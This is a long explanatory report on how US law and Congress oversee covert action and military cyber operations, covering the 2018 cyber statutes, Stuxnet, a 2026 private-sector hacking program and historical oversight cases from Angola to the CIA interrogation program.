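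A separate opinion on the boat strikes is still secret. It reportedly treats them as lawful acts in an armed conflict and says that the people who carry them out are protected from prosecution. The opinion on the raid mentions the strikes in passing and hints at the reasoning. It says that the law of war permits killing civilians who join in hostilities "by assisting in war-sustaining activities". By that reasoning, the crews of drug boats become targets if drug money sustains the cartels' war. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects this, because helping to sustain a war is not the same as fighting in it. Other critics deny that there is any armed conflict. If they are right, the crews are criminal suspects whom the military may not kill on sight.

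### What Congress and the courts have done since

In October 2025, the Senate narrowly rejected a measure that would have required its approval for new attacks. After the raid, Senate Republicans dismissed a war powers resolution on Venezuela. By then, Rubio had written to the Foreign Relations Committee that Trump would seek authorization before any "major military operations" in Venezuela, "circumstances permitting", and had agreed to testify on January 28. The promise leaves Trump much discretion, since his administration did not think the January raid needed authorization.

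Congress pressed harder for information. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill included language that would cut Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over unedited footage of the boat strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion*.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued for the secret opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in December 2025. In July 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told Congress that it was wrong to accuse the administration of hiding its legal basis. The plaintiffs cited his testimony, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Govt. Response Letter re Blanche Testimony* (2026) argues that it was not specific enough to count as publicly adopting the opinion.

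By September 30 the strikes had killed 234 people. That day the judge found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" and ordered the government to let him read it in private, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). He rejected several of the government's grounds for secrecy but left open whether the opinion was protected as confidential advice to the President. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the two sides were still arguing that question in late November.

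On December 1, 2026, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urged Congress in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* to use the next defense authorization act to end the strikes. The previous year's act had required records of the strikes but had let them continue.

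## Military and CIA operations in cyberspace

During the January 2026 raid on Caracas, much of the city lost power. President Trump suggested the same day that American expertise had turned off the lights. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed U.S. Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations on computer networks, among the organizations that supported the raid. If its hackers cut the power, they were supporting a military operation that the President announced within hours, so their work would have been a traditional military activity even under the test that Congress's conferees wrote in 1991. That test is poorly suited to most cyber operations, which don't support a public operation.

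### Why hacking strains the categories

Hackers who break into a foreign network have to hide, because an owner who notices them can shut them out, sometimes just by installing an update. They usually also hide who they work for. An ordinary military operation on a network can therefore look a lot like a covert action.

Much of this work also takes place in countries the United States is not fighting. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, describes "steady, continuous engagement below the threshold of armed conflict". The 1991 test requires hostilities to be ongoing or "anticipated".

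The hardest problem is that the same access can be used for spying and for sabotage. Watching a power station and destroying it take different equipment, but on a network, one operator can use the same implanted software to copy files from a control system and then shut it down. Watford, an Army lawyer, points out that minutes or seconds may separate the two acts. The law on covert action exempts an activity whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence, but an agency that keeps its access in case it proves useful may not have settled on a purpose. The network's owner can't tell what the implant is for, and may treat spying as preparation for an attack.

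### Stuxnet

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian security company found in June 2010. Its behavior is well established because researchers at Symantec and elsewhere analyzed the code. It spread between Windows computers, partly on USB drives, and looked for Siemens industrial controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motors. When it found them, it changed the motors' speed while showing the operators normal readings. The arrangement matched the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

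The attribution of Stuxnet rests on press reports. In January 2009 *The New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had authorized covert action to sabotage Iran's nuclear program. In June 2012 its reporter David Sanger wrote that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet in a program called Olympic Games, which began under Bush and which President Obama expanded. By his account, the first code only mapped the targeted plant's systems and sent back the results, and the destructive versions came later.

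The American government has never officially acknowledged a role in Stuxnet. In 2016 General James Cartwright, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI during its investigation of the leaks to reporters. His plea doesn't establish who wrote the code, but the investigation strongly suggests that the leaked information included real secrets.

If Sanger's account is right, the mapping was intelligence collection and needed no finding, but wrecking the centrifuges did need one. It was meant to influence military conditions in Iran, the government hid its role, and it was not part of a wider operation that the government planned to acknowledge. Under the 1991 test, it would have needed a finding even if soldiers had been in charge. The 2009 report suggests that Bush did sign a finding, but no text is public. If Cyber Command attacked the same plant today,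 it probably would not need a finding, because Congress changed the rule in August 2018.

### The rule of 2018

The conferees on that year's defense act explained that the Pentagon had trouble getting other agencies to agree to its cyber operations. One reason was doubt about whether secret military operations on networks were traditional military activities or covert actions that required a finding. Congress removed most of the doubt in section 394(c) of Title 10. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as a traditional military activity if it meets these conditions:

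- It is a military activity in cyberspace, or a preparatory action associated with one.
- The President or the Secretary of Defense has authorized it.
- It is secret, and the government intends that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It is part of a military operation plan that the President or the Secretary has approved "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by the President or the Secretary"; or it is meant to deter or defend against attacks on the United States or on Defense Department systems; or it supports "information related capabilities", which roughly means efforts to influence or deceive an opponent.

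The exemption here requires an intention to conceal, as does the 2019 law on the military's secret influence operations, even though such an intention would normally point to covert action. Congress also dropped the requirement that the American role in some wider operation be open.

The words "or as directed" are awkward. They may mean that an order from the Secretary is enough, whatever the operation is for, but this reading is doubtful because it would make the other grounds unnecessary. They may instead require an operation plan, which need not anticipate hostilities if the Secretary has directed it. The difference is small in practice because staff officers can write a plan. On either reading, the military can attack a network in a country at peace with the United States, and another part of section 394 affirms that it may operate where there are no hostilities.

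The rule does not cover the CIA, whose part in a joint operation still needs separate analysis. It also does not clearly cover a soldier who pays a foreign technician to carry a USB drive into a plant. The payment might be an "associated preparatory action", a term Congress left undefined, but it is also the kind of recruitment that the Senate Intelligence Committee considered more than routine in 1990. As with preparation on the ground, the intelligence committees are still entitled to hear about any intelligence collection by military hackers. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) notes a similar reservation in the statute that governs Cyber Command. That statute gives the command no authority for activities that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Pentagon carried them out as intelligence activities.

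Section 394 does not approve any particular operation. It provides for operations "when appropriately authorized" and does not change the War Powers Resolution. Congress has since added authority for particular targets. In 2022 it allowed the President to send Cyber Command into foreign networks if he determines that a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the government or on critical infrastructure. In 2023 it allowed the Secretary of Defense to operate in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border.

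### What the Pentagon must report, and when

As of August 2025, three sections of Title 10 set out what the defense committees receive about military cyber operations. Section 394 itself provides only for a quarterly briefing, but another of its subsections preserves the separate duty to report sensitive operations under section 395. Some writers have overlooked that subsection and concluded that Congress hears about military cyber operations only every three months.

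Section 484 requires the quarterly briefings from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the head of Cyber Command and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or people they designate. The briefings must cover "all offensive and significant defensive" military operations in cyberspace during the previous quarter and any new presidential directives and delegations of authority, according to the U.S. Code. The committees get a classified summary and an unclassified memorandum.

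Section 395 requires written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours after it takes place, the same limit that section 130f sets for raids. To be sensitive, an operation under the U.S. Code must meet three conditions:

1. The armed forces carry it out, whether for offense or defense.
2. They intend a "cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including its proxy forces elsewhere. The United States must either not be in hostilities with that target or not have publicly acknowledged that it is.
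3. There is a medium or high rating on at least one measure: expected or actual collateral effects, intelligence gained or lost, the probability of political retaliation, or the probability of detection when the military wants to avoid it. The Secretary may also decide that an operation deserves notice regardless of these ratings.

Most operations that would worry a legislator should meet this definition. An attack on a foreign government's bank records in peacetime, for example, would probably invite retaliation. The definition also covers the cartels that the Trump administration has designated as foreign terrorist organizations. It usually doesn't cover a gang that extorts money by locking hospitals' computers, unless the gang is a state's proxy or the Secretary decides to report the operation anyway. Reporting it on that basis would arguably stretch his discretion past the second condition.

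Section 396 fills some of the gaps. When the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, and a military department has approved that use under international law, the defense committees must receive written notice within 48 hours. This rule applies to any target, including a criminal gang or an enemy in an open war. Every quarter, the committees also receive the combined results of the military's legal reviews of such weapons (the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*). But military hackers who log in with a stolen password and delete files may not have used a "weapon". Read literally, the 48-hour rule also doesn't cover a weapon that no department has reviewed.

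The claim that reporting is just quarterly therefore holds only for operations that rate low on every measure or have targets outside section 395, and only if nobody uses an approved weapon. The officials who plan an operation also largely control its ratings, so an optimistic estimate can delay the report by three months.

Ali argued in 2019 that section 395 would not cover preparation on networks before a conventional military operation, such as the strike on North Korea that officials were reportedly considering in early 2018. Congress has since rewritten the definition of "sensitive". If Cyber Command disabled North Korean radar the night before an air strike, that should now qualify, because the United States would not yet be in hostilities. Ali's argument still seems sound for an earlier stage. Software that just maintains access to the radar network has arguably had no "cyber effect",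 and the 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress starts only after an operation. Such software could stay there for years and be reported to Congress only in a quarterly briefing.

Both 48-hour rules exclude covert action. None of the three sections requires notice before an operation begins.

### Who gives the approval

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Obama signed in 2012 and *The Guardian* published the next year, generally required the President's approval for cyber operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Other agencies reviewed proposals first and could raise objections.

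Trump replaced this directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is secret. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Cooper and Chertoff write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) that its purpose was to let military commanders operate more freely.

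Section 394 and NSPM-13 came within days of each other. The statute removed the need for a presidential finding, and the memorandum let the President delegate the decision. Either change would have mattered less alone, since a President could have kept every decision for himself under section 394.

At first the congressional defense committees could not read NSPM-13. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the President to give them access. The news site CyberScoop reported in 2022 that the Biden administration had considered reducing the Pentagon's powers, partly because the State Department wanted more say. It also reported that Biden was preparing to keep most of those powers. Cooper and Chertoff refer to "successor policies", whose terms are not public.

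In 2018 Trump reportedly signed a finding that let the CIA approve many of its own covert cyber operations without going back to the White House, according to former officials cited by Yahoo News in July 2020. The finding reportedly named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and made it easier for the agency to damage infrastructure, attack banks, and steal and publish documents. The former officials said the CIA had since carried out at least a dozen operations. The government has not confirmed the finding, and it is not publicly known whether Trump reported it to the full intelligence committees or only to the Gang of Eight.

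If the report is accurate, this is the kind of broad finding the Church Committee warned about. An important difference from NSPM-13 is that section 3093 still requires written notice to Congress of each significant undertaking.

### One blackout by two routes

Suppose a foreign navy threatens to blockade an American ally. The United States isn't fighting the navy's country, but wants to be able to black out the fleet's home port for six hours without ever admitting it. American hackers get into the power company's network in March, plant destructive code in June and cut the power on October 10.

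| Step | Cyber Command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Break in and map the grid (March) | Military approval; the intelligence committees have a right to know if this is intelligence collection | No finding if the main purpose is intelligence; the intelligence committees have a right to know |
| Plant the code (June) | The President or the Secretary authorizes it; no finding | The President signs a finding first, unless one already covers it |
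| Decide to cut the power | The President, or the Secretary under delegated authority | The President, or the CIA if a standing finding allows it |
| Tell Congress about the blackout | Defense committees, in writing, by October 12; briefing the next quarter | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight, in writing, normally before October 10 |
| If the operation leaks or fails | Immediate notice to the defense committees of a leak | Prompt word to the intelligence committees of a significant failure |

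The military operation would surely be "sensitive", because a blackout in a port city could harm hospital patients and its government would want to retaliate. If the Secretary directs the operation under an approved plan, it easily meets the conditions of section 394. Section 395 then requires written notice to the defense committees within two days of the blackout. The committees may have learned about the code in a briefing that summer, but only if the briefers counted planting it as an offensive operation or a clandestine activity worth describing.

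A CIA lawyer would want the finding before June, when the agency starts spending money on sabotage. Even if the reported 2018 finding already covers such an attack, causing a blackout is almost certainly a significant undertaking, because it could kill someone and its exposure would do serious diplomatic damage. The members of Congress who receive findings should therefore be told in time to object, although nobody has to wait for their answer.

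The two routes can also be combined. The CIA could break into the grid to collect intelligence, then give its access to Cyber Command in September. The blackout would then be a military operation and need no finding. It is less clear whether the handover would need one, because it could be routine support to another exempt activity or real participation in the sabotage. Officials could also decide very late whether to label a network operation military or CIA, since changing the agency in charge may only mean passing on a password. In the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, that change meant lending people and helicopters, which many officials would notice.

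### Speed, deterrence and what goes unseen

Delegation makes most sense against an attack in progress. If foreign hackers are erasing a hospital's records, an hour's delay does harm, and the route to their servers may be gone by evening. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy, which Watford quotes, calls for stopping malicious activity "at its source". Legislators have often wanted more such action. *The Domestic Legal Framework* (2020), Chesney's later study of military cyber operations, describes a letter that senators of both parties sent to the head of Cyber Command in April 2020 about hackers attacking health services and research during the pandemic. Chesney sees the law in this area as the product of "recurring and constructive congressional engagement".

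The argument from speed is weaker for the blackout, because the hackers prepared for seven months and a President could have signed a finding at any point in that time. In an emergency, he could have decided first and signed afterwards. Speed is a reason to let the Secretary decide, but a poor reason to wait until afterwards to tell Congress about an attack that the government planned in the spring.

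Deterrence is a separate problem, because section 394 allows operations "to deter" that nobody outside the government is supposed to attribute to the United States. Such an operation can still deter its target if the target guesses who was responsible or an American official tells it privately, but other governments learn less from it. In March 2021 General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told senators that the command had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. That number shows how active the command was but not whether the operations deterred anyone, and outsiders have little other evidence.

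In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Cyber Command had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Two administration officials believed that Trump had not been briefed in detail. Some officials had hesitated to tell him much, in case he cancelled the operation or mentioned it to foreign officials. Trump called the story untrue. If the report was right, the military had taken one of the riskier steps available in peacetime against a nuclear power, and the President might have been able to say truthfully that he hadn't known the details. Findings exist largely to prevent presidents from being able to say that. A broad finding might not have prevented it either, but the President would have had to give notice of a significant undertaking, so his staff would at least have had a reason to ask him about it.

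The intelligence committees oversee the spying that makes these attacks possible, but notices under section 395 go only to the defense committees. Watford would resolve the overlap by moving oversight of military-led intelligence collection to the armed services committees. Commanders could then describe a mixed operation once, to one set of legislators, but nobody in Congress would compare the military's use of a network with the CIA's use of the same one. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in August 2026 that barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 secret programs impede oversight. It was writing about space, where the defense committees have agreed to give it access to some military programs. A similar arrangement would make sense for cyber operations, and giving the intelligence committees a copy of each section 395 notice would have very little downside.

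### Hacking by private companies

In 2026 the administration began bringing in companies that belong to neither chain of command. Its March cyber strategy described a need to "unleash the private sector", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding cyber capabilities against transnational crime*. On August 12 Trump ordered the Homeland Security Department's National Coordination Center to set up a program in which approved American companies spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' networks.

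The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts two officials in charge, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. Every operation requires their review and written approval. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum doesn't specify whether anyone else may approve such an operation. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contracts. If hackers conducting an operation find that they have targeted an American by mistake, they must stop and report it.

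Cooper and Chertoff think this looks more like defense contracting than "hack back", in which victims pursue their attackers on their own. Part of the reason is that breaking into computers is a federal crime, with an exemption for the lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The memorandum relies on that exemption by keeping the companies under federal control, but no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private contractor.

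If companies act "exclusively" on the government's behalf, their operations are activities of the United States Government, which is the first element of the definition of covert action. Suppose a company secretly destroys the servers of a large scam center abroad, and the government intends to hide its own role. The aim could well be to influence economic conditions there. Section 394 doesn't exempt the operation, because it isn't military. The exception for traditional law enforcement may not apply either if the host country hasn't consented. Some operations in the program may therefore need a presidential finding, which would have to disclose that a third party was taking part.

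That risk grows because the memorandum presumes that a criminal group is independent of any foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A company might attack another state's proxies, believing them to be a criminal gang. The published text requires annual reports to two White House officials and mentions no report to Congress, though a classified annex may add other requirements.

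In May, before the August program existed, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a limit on government support for private hacking. Section 613 of its authorization bill would forbid intelligence agencies to provide intelligence or other support for offensive cyber operations by nongovernmental groups, unless those groups operate under intelligence or presidential authorities. That would stop the NSA from quietly helping a bank attack its attackers. It might have little effect on the August program, because the companies involved could say they work under a presidential memorandum. The bill also cites FBI figures that foreign scammers and extortionists took at least $7.6 billion from Americans in 2025. It declares these criminals valid targets for intelligence operations under existing authorities, and those operations would remain subject to the ordinary rules on findings.

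Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, considers the program an important signal to adversaries but thinks much depends on how the government carries it out and how much risk companies will accept. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the administration was still choosing people to lead the program and had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them from liability.

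## What notifying Congress has and has not prevented

Presidents have had to report covert action to Congress since the end of 1974. The reports have sometimes restrained them, mostly when many legislators were paying attention and the operation was already becoming public. Secret notice to a handful of members has restrained them much less.

### What would count as evidence

Notice could restrain a President in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

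- Officials may drop or shrink a plan because they will have to tell Congress about it. To show this, one would need internal records in which they give that reason before any legislator has objected.
- A member may object in private and change the President's mind. That would take a record of the objection and a later change that has no better explanation.
- Congress may cut off the money. This is the easiest to check because spending bans are usually public, but members may have learned of the operation from a newspaper, and the money may not have stopped.
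- Notice may leave a record that investigators can use later. For this to restrain anyone, officials must expect to suffer for what is in it.

### Angola and the fear of leaks

The best evidence of deterrence comes from Angola. In 1975, as Portugal withdrew from Angola, President Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted to secretly help Jonas Savimbi's UNITA and other rivals of a Soviet-backed movement, to keep that movement from taking power. The new Hughes-Ryan Amendment required them to tell six congressional committees.

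*Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025) quotes declassified minutes from 1975. In February, Kissinger told the 40 Committee that there would be no new covert operations until the reporting problem was sorted out. That summer, before Congress had passed any law on Angola, CIA director William Colby proposed sending money to the rebels there and letting them buy their own weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he said.

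Ford went ahead anyway, and by September his advisers were discussing American arms. Kissinger pointed out that Congress had been informed. Colby replied, "Confidentially," and warned of an uproar if the public found out. He seems to have feared exposure more than the committees' opinion, and telling six committees made exposure more likely.

Congress then used its power over spending. An appropriations rider sponsored by Senator John Tunney banned covert military aid to Angola, and in June 1976 Ford signed the Clark Amendment, named for Senator Dick Clark, which barred aid for military operations there unless Congress expressly authorized it. Both had substantial Republican support, and their effect lasted for years. The CIA's director in the Carter administration thought Tunney's ban was so vague that it might rule out even propaganda against Cuban troops in Angola. When the White House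 quietly asked some members of Congress in 1978 about doing more, someone leaked the conversations, and the administration had to deny that it wanted new covert programs.

The bans did not end outside support for Savimbi. Limited American help continued under Carter, and both he and President Reagan encouraged countries such as South Africa and Saudi Arabia to provide more. Congress repealed the Clark Amendment in 1985, after Reagan campaigned for repeal so openly that little secrecy remained.

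Nedal and Schramm also measured how much of each year's floor debate in Congress concerned intelligence oversight, and compared this with the known covert American attempts to overthrow foreign governments from 1947 to 1989. When attention was high (at its 90th percentile), the estimated chance of a new attempt against a given country was less than a third of what it was when attention was low (at its 10th). Whether the President's opponents controlled Congress made no detectable difference. The operations had become rarer before the reforms of 1974 and 1975, and they became more common again in the 1980s, when many of the new rules still applied.

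This is decent evidence that Presidents worry about congressional attention, but it is little evidence about notification, because findings, unlike floor speeches, are secret. Attention was also high in the years after Vietnam and Watergate, when Presidents had other reasons to be careful, and a statistical model can't fully separate those reasons from the effect of attention. The Angola minutes are more persuasive because they record officials explaining their reasoning.

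The same study describes a White House meeting in April 1979 about helping rebels in Afghanistan. Officials worried that a finding would require them to tell seven committees, and they looked for a lawful way to delay the report until the operation was under way. In 1980 Congress reduced the number of committees to two. The change probably protected secrets, but the old rule had deterred officials largely because so many people would hear about an operation.

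### Nicaragua and the Boland Amendments

Congress's fight over the contras is the clearest test of whether cutting off money works. Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, knew from the CIA's reports that the agency was supporting the contras. According to Just Security, he joined the public debate only after major newspapers had published details and liberal members had proposed ending the program. The first Boland Amendment, passed in December 1982 after a House vote of 411 to 0, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" Nicaragua's government.

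The law's wording left an obvious way around it. The administration said its purpose was to intercept weapons bound for El Salvador, and the aid continued. In 1983 Boland arranged a secret session of the House so that every member could hear about the operation before voting on a stricter law. The session gave informed members a rare chance to explain their objections to the colleagues whose votes they needed.

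The Senate's attitude changed in 1984, when Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican who chaired its intelligence committee, learned that the CIA had mined Nicaragua's harbors without properly informing him. He protested publicly. That October, Congress passed a second Boland Amendment, which banned any military support for the contras, whatever its purpose. The ban applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities".

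White House staff decided that the National Security Council's staff was not such an entity, and Oliver North ran the supply operation from there. In 1985, legislators asked about press reports of his activities. Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, denied that the staff was breaking the law, and the legislators did not press much further. McFarlane later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

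The funding ban probably still made the operation smaller and clumsier. The $34 million that Reagan and his staff raised abroad was far less than the $100 million that Congress approved for the contras in 1986, after it changed its mind. But the ban also moved the operation to people who told the intelligence committees nothing, so Congress knew less about American policy in Nicaragua than it had before.

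Later restrictions on Angola were less absolute. Under President George H. W. Bush, two dissenting Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee worked with the chairman of the House's Africa subcommittee on a bill that tied military aid for the rebels to progress toward elections and to a matching Soviet withdrawal. The Senate and the President accepted the approach. Just Security's account, by the subcommittee's former staff director, who took part in the events, quotes a top American official who later acknowledged that the approach had "a positive effect on both sides" of the conflict. But Savimbi rejected the results of the 1992 election, and the civil war resumed. The conditions gave the administration less reason to evade the law than a total ban would have, because it could keep helping the rebels while it negotiated.

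### When Congress wants more

Notifying Congress can't restrain a President if the legislators who are notified support the operation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, many members of both parties wanted the CIA to do more for the rebels. Representative Charles Wilson used his seat on the defense appropriations subcommittee to send them extra money, often bypassing the intelligence committees. Seventy-five members sponsored a resolution in 1984 calling for material aid, and the CIA and the State Department lobbied to weaken it.

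Blocking a covert action can also leave a President with a more violent option. In the late 1980s the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee resisted several covert plans to remove Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, and Bush's advisers complained of micromanagement. In December 1989 Bush invaded openly with 27,000 troops, and 23 Americans and several hundred Panamanians died. Bush might have invaded anyway, since a covert plan could have failed, but Panama is hard to count simply as a success for oversight.

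### The surveillance program and Rockefeller's letter

After September 11, the executive branch told a few legislators about two controversial programs, and neither changed much as a result. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The White House briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees and sometimes the party leaders. It is doubtful that the law allowed such a limited briefing, because the program was intelligence collection and not covert action. The members who were briefed still faced the same restrictions as the Gang of Eight.

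On July 17, 2003, after one of these briefings, Senator John D. Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

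Nothing public suggests that the letter changed the program. Bush did change it in March 2004, after senior Justice Department officials concluded that part of it was unlawful and prepared to resign. Unlike Rockefeller, they had read the legal opinions, could discuss them with one another, and could make front-page news by resigning.

*The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, and Rockefeller released his letter a few days later. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, accused him of feigning helplessness and said Rockefeller had never shown such concern in their briefings. Roberts had a point, since a senator can hold up a nomination or demand a meeting with the President, but Rockefeller had lacked the information to know whether the program warranted such steps. The letter left a record, mostly of his own doubts, and did not lead to anyone being punished. In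 2008, with Rockefeller's support, Congress authorized much of this surveillance by statute and granted immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped.

### The interrogation program

In December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of the CIA's detention program. The study gives unusually exact dates for when people knew what. The table also includes two events, in February 2003 and November 2005, from other public records.

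| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | The CIA begins waterboarding Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner |
| September 2002 | The CIA first briefs the leaders of the intelligence committees on its harsh techniques |
| February 2003 | Jane Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat, urges the CIA in writing not to destroy its videotapes of the interrogations |
| November 2005 | The CIA destroys the tapes |
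| April 2006 | The CIA first briefs President Bush on the specific techniques, according to its own records; it has already used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone them |
| September 6, 2006 | The CIA briefs the full Senate committee, on the day Bush acknowledges the program publicly; 117 of the 119 known prisoners have already entered CIA custody |

Even the leaders of the intelligence committees first heard about the CIA's interrogation program after it had started, so they had no chance to advise against it beforehand. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, asked for more information. The CIA did not provide it, and its officers noted in internal emails that he would leave the committee in January. The Senate committee's study also found that the CIA gave members inaccurate accounts of the program for years. The agency denied misleading Congress deliberately,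 and the committee's Republicans disputed many of the study's conclusions.

The briefings left no agreed record of what members knew. Nancy Pelosi, who attended the House briefing in September 2002, later said that the CIA had described waterboarding as lawful but had not told her it was already in use. The CIA's records indicated otherwise. Each side can blame the other in such a dispute, and legislators who heard something and did nothing have a reason to discourage further discussion.

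Congress did more to limit the program once more members knew about it. The House in December 2007 and the Senate in February 2008 voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009, and Congress put it into law in 2015, a year after the committee published its study. The written record contributed to this lasting reform, but it came mostly from CIA documents that the committee's staff spent years reading, and the original briefings contributed little. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation of the program in 2012 without charging anyone.

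Officials also have some reason to think that later blame will be bearable. *Don't Just Investigate. Fix It* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) cites the pardons of Iran-Contra figures as one of several failures to hold officials responsible. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including McFarlane, in December 1992.

### The program Panetta disclosed

On June 24, 2009, Leon Panetta, four months into his job as CIA director, told both intelligence committees about a program that the agency had kept from them since 2001. He had learned of it the day before and ended it. According to press reports, the CIA had planned to send small teams to kill or capture leaders of al-Qaeda, and Vice President Cheney had told the agency not to inform Congress.

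Defenders replied that the program had never become operational and that Bush's 2001 memorandum already allowed the CIA to kill al-Qaeda's leaders. Neither argument is absurd, since agencies discuss many plans they never carry out. But the program reportedly went through several versions over almost eight years and cost money, and agency heads had a duty to keep the committees informed of significant anticipated activities as well as current ones.

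The committees learned of the program only because a new director, himself a former congressman, chose to tell them. It is impossible to know how many similar programs less forthcoming directors have ended or continued without telling the committees.

The disclosure strengthened the case for the notification rules that Congress adopted in 2010. Nedal and Schramm note that Obama had threatened to veto the bill over these rules, although his own party controlled Congress and had written the rules. Presidents of both parties evidently think that wider notice would put them at a disadvantage.

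### Why the committees often do little

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) drew a distinction that political scientists still use. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine what an agency does to look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for complaints from people the agency has harmed, interest groups or reporters. Relying on alarms can be sensible, because it saves legislators from inspecting everything and directs them to what voters care about.

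Oversight that relies on complaints works badly for secret operations, because the people who might complain don't know what has happened or who did it. The notification rules are meant to make up for this by having the executive branch report on itself, but it may prefer to deal with problems quietly. With Nicaragua and the surveillance program, Congress acted because of newspaper reports rather than notification from the executive branch.

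The alternative is for legislators to patrol, but few have much reason to. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart interviewed more than 80 current and former officials, legislators and staff members. Nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She attributes this mainly to electoral incentives. Voters seldom ask about intelligence, committee members can't boast about secret work, and no district depends on spying the way Iowa depends on farming.

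Members have little time or incentive to become experts in intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Graham thought that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate abolished that term limit in 2005, but at the time of Zegart's essay the House still limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms. Zegart also argues, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that both chambers have refused to give the intelligence committees control of appropriations. If an intelligence committee threatens to cut an agency's budget, the agency can appeal to the appropriators.

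Zegart also found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. These figures are suggestive at best, because a committee can learn more from one long staff visit to the CIA than from a dozen hearings. The evidence about expertise and incentives is more convincing and fits what Rockefeller wrote about himself.

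Some members of Congress don't want to oversee covert action at all. Not knowing about an operation keeps them from sharing the blame if it fails. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, finds that "cheerleaders" for the intelligence agencies have outnumbered members who demand accountability. *From Consensus to Fracture* (2026) similarly describes Congress as often preferring to keep its distance from covert operations during the Cold War.

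### The successes nobody hears about

Defenders of the system reply that the public hears about oversight's failures but not its successes. If a CIA lawyer stops a foolish plan because the committees would object, nobody outside the agency will know. Zegart, though a critic, agrees that such restraint can be potent and that from outside it "looks like no oversight at all". Some intelligence officials call the fear of a future hearing "the threat of the green felt table".

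There is some evidence that expected opposition in Congress restrains officials. The Angola minutes, which became public decades later, repeatedly show officials talking themselves out of taking action. Nedal and Schramm find that expected opposition also made Reagan's officials reluctant to intervene in Suriname and to do more for Libyan dissidents. In 2004 *Time* reported that Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, had objected fiercely to a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's upcoming election, and that the administration had scaled it back. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the administration had gone ahead by other means, but the administration denied this. If *Time* was right, this is a rare public example of a private objection that worked, at least for a while.

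Secrecy also hides failures. If Panetta had not disclosed the program, it might still look like a case in which nothing happened. Historians can check the claim for the 1970s because the government has released minutes from those years, but for operations since 2001 outsiders mostly have to trust the participants. The committees could help without revealing much to an enemy by publishing, some years later, only the number of findings they received and the number of operations a President changed or dropped after they objected.

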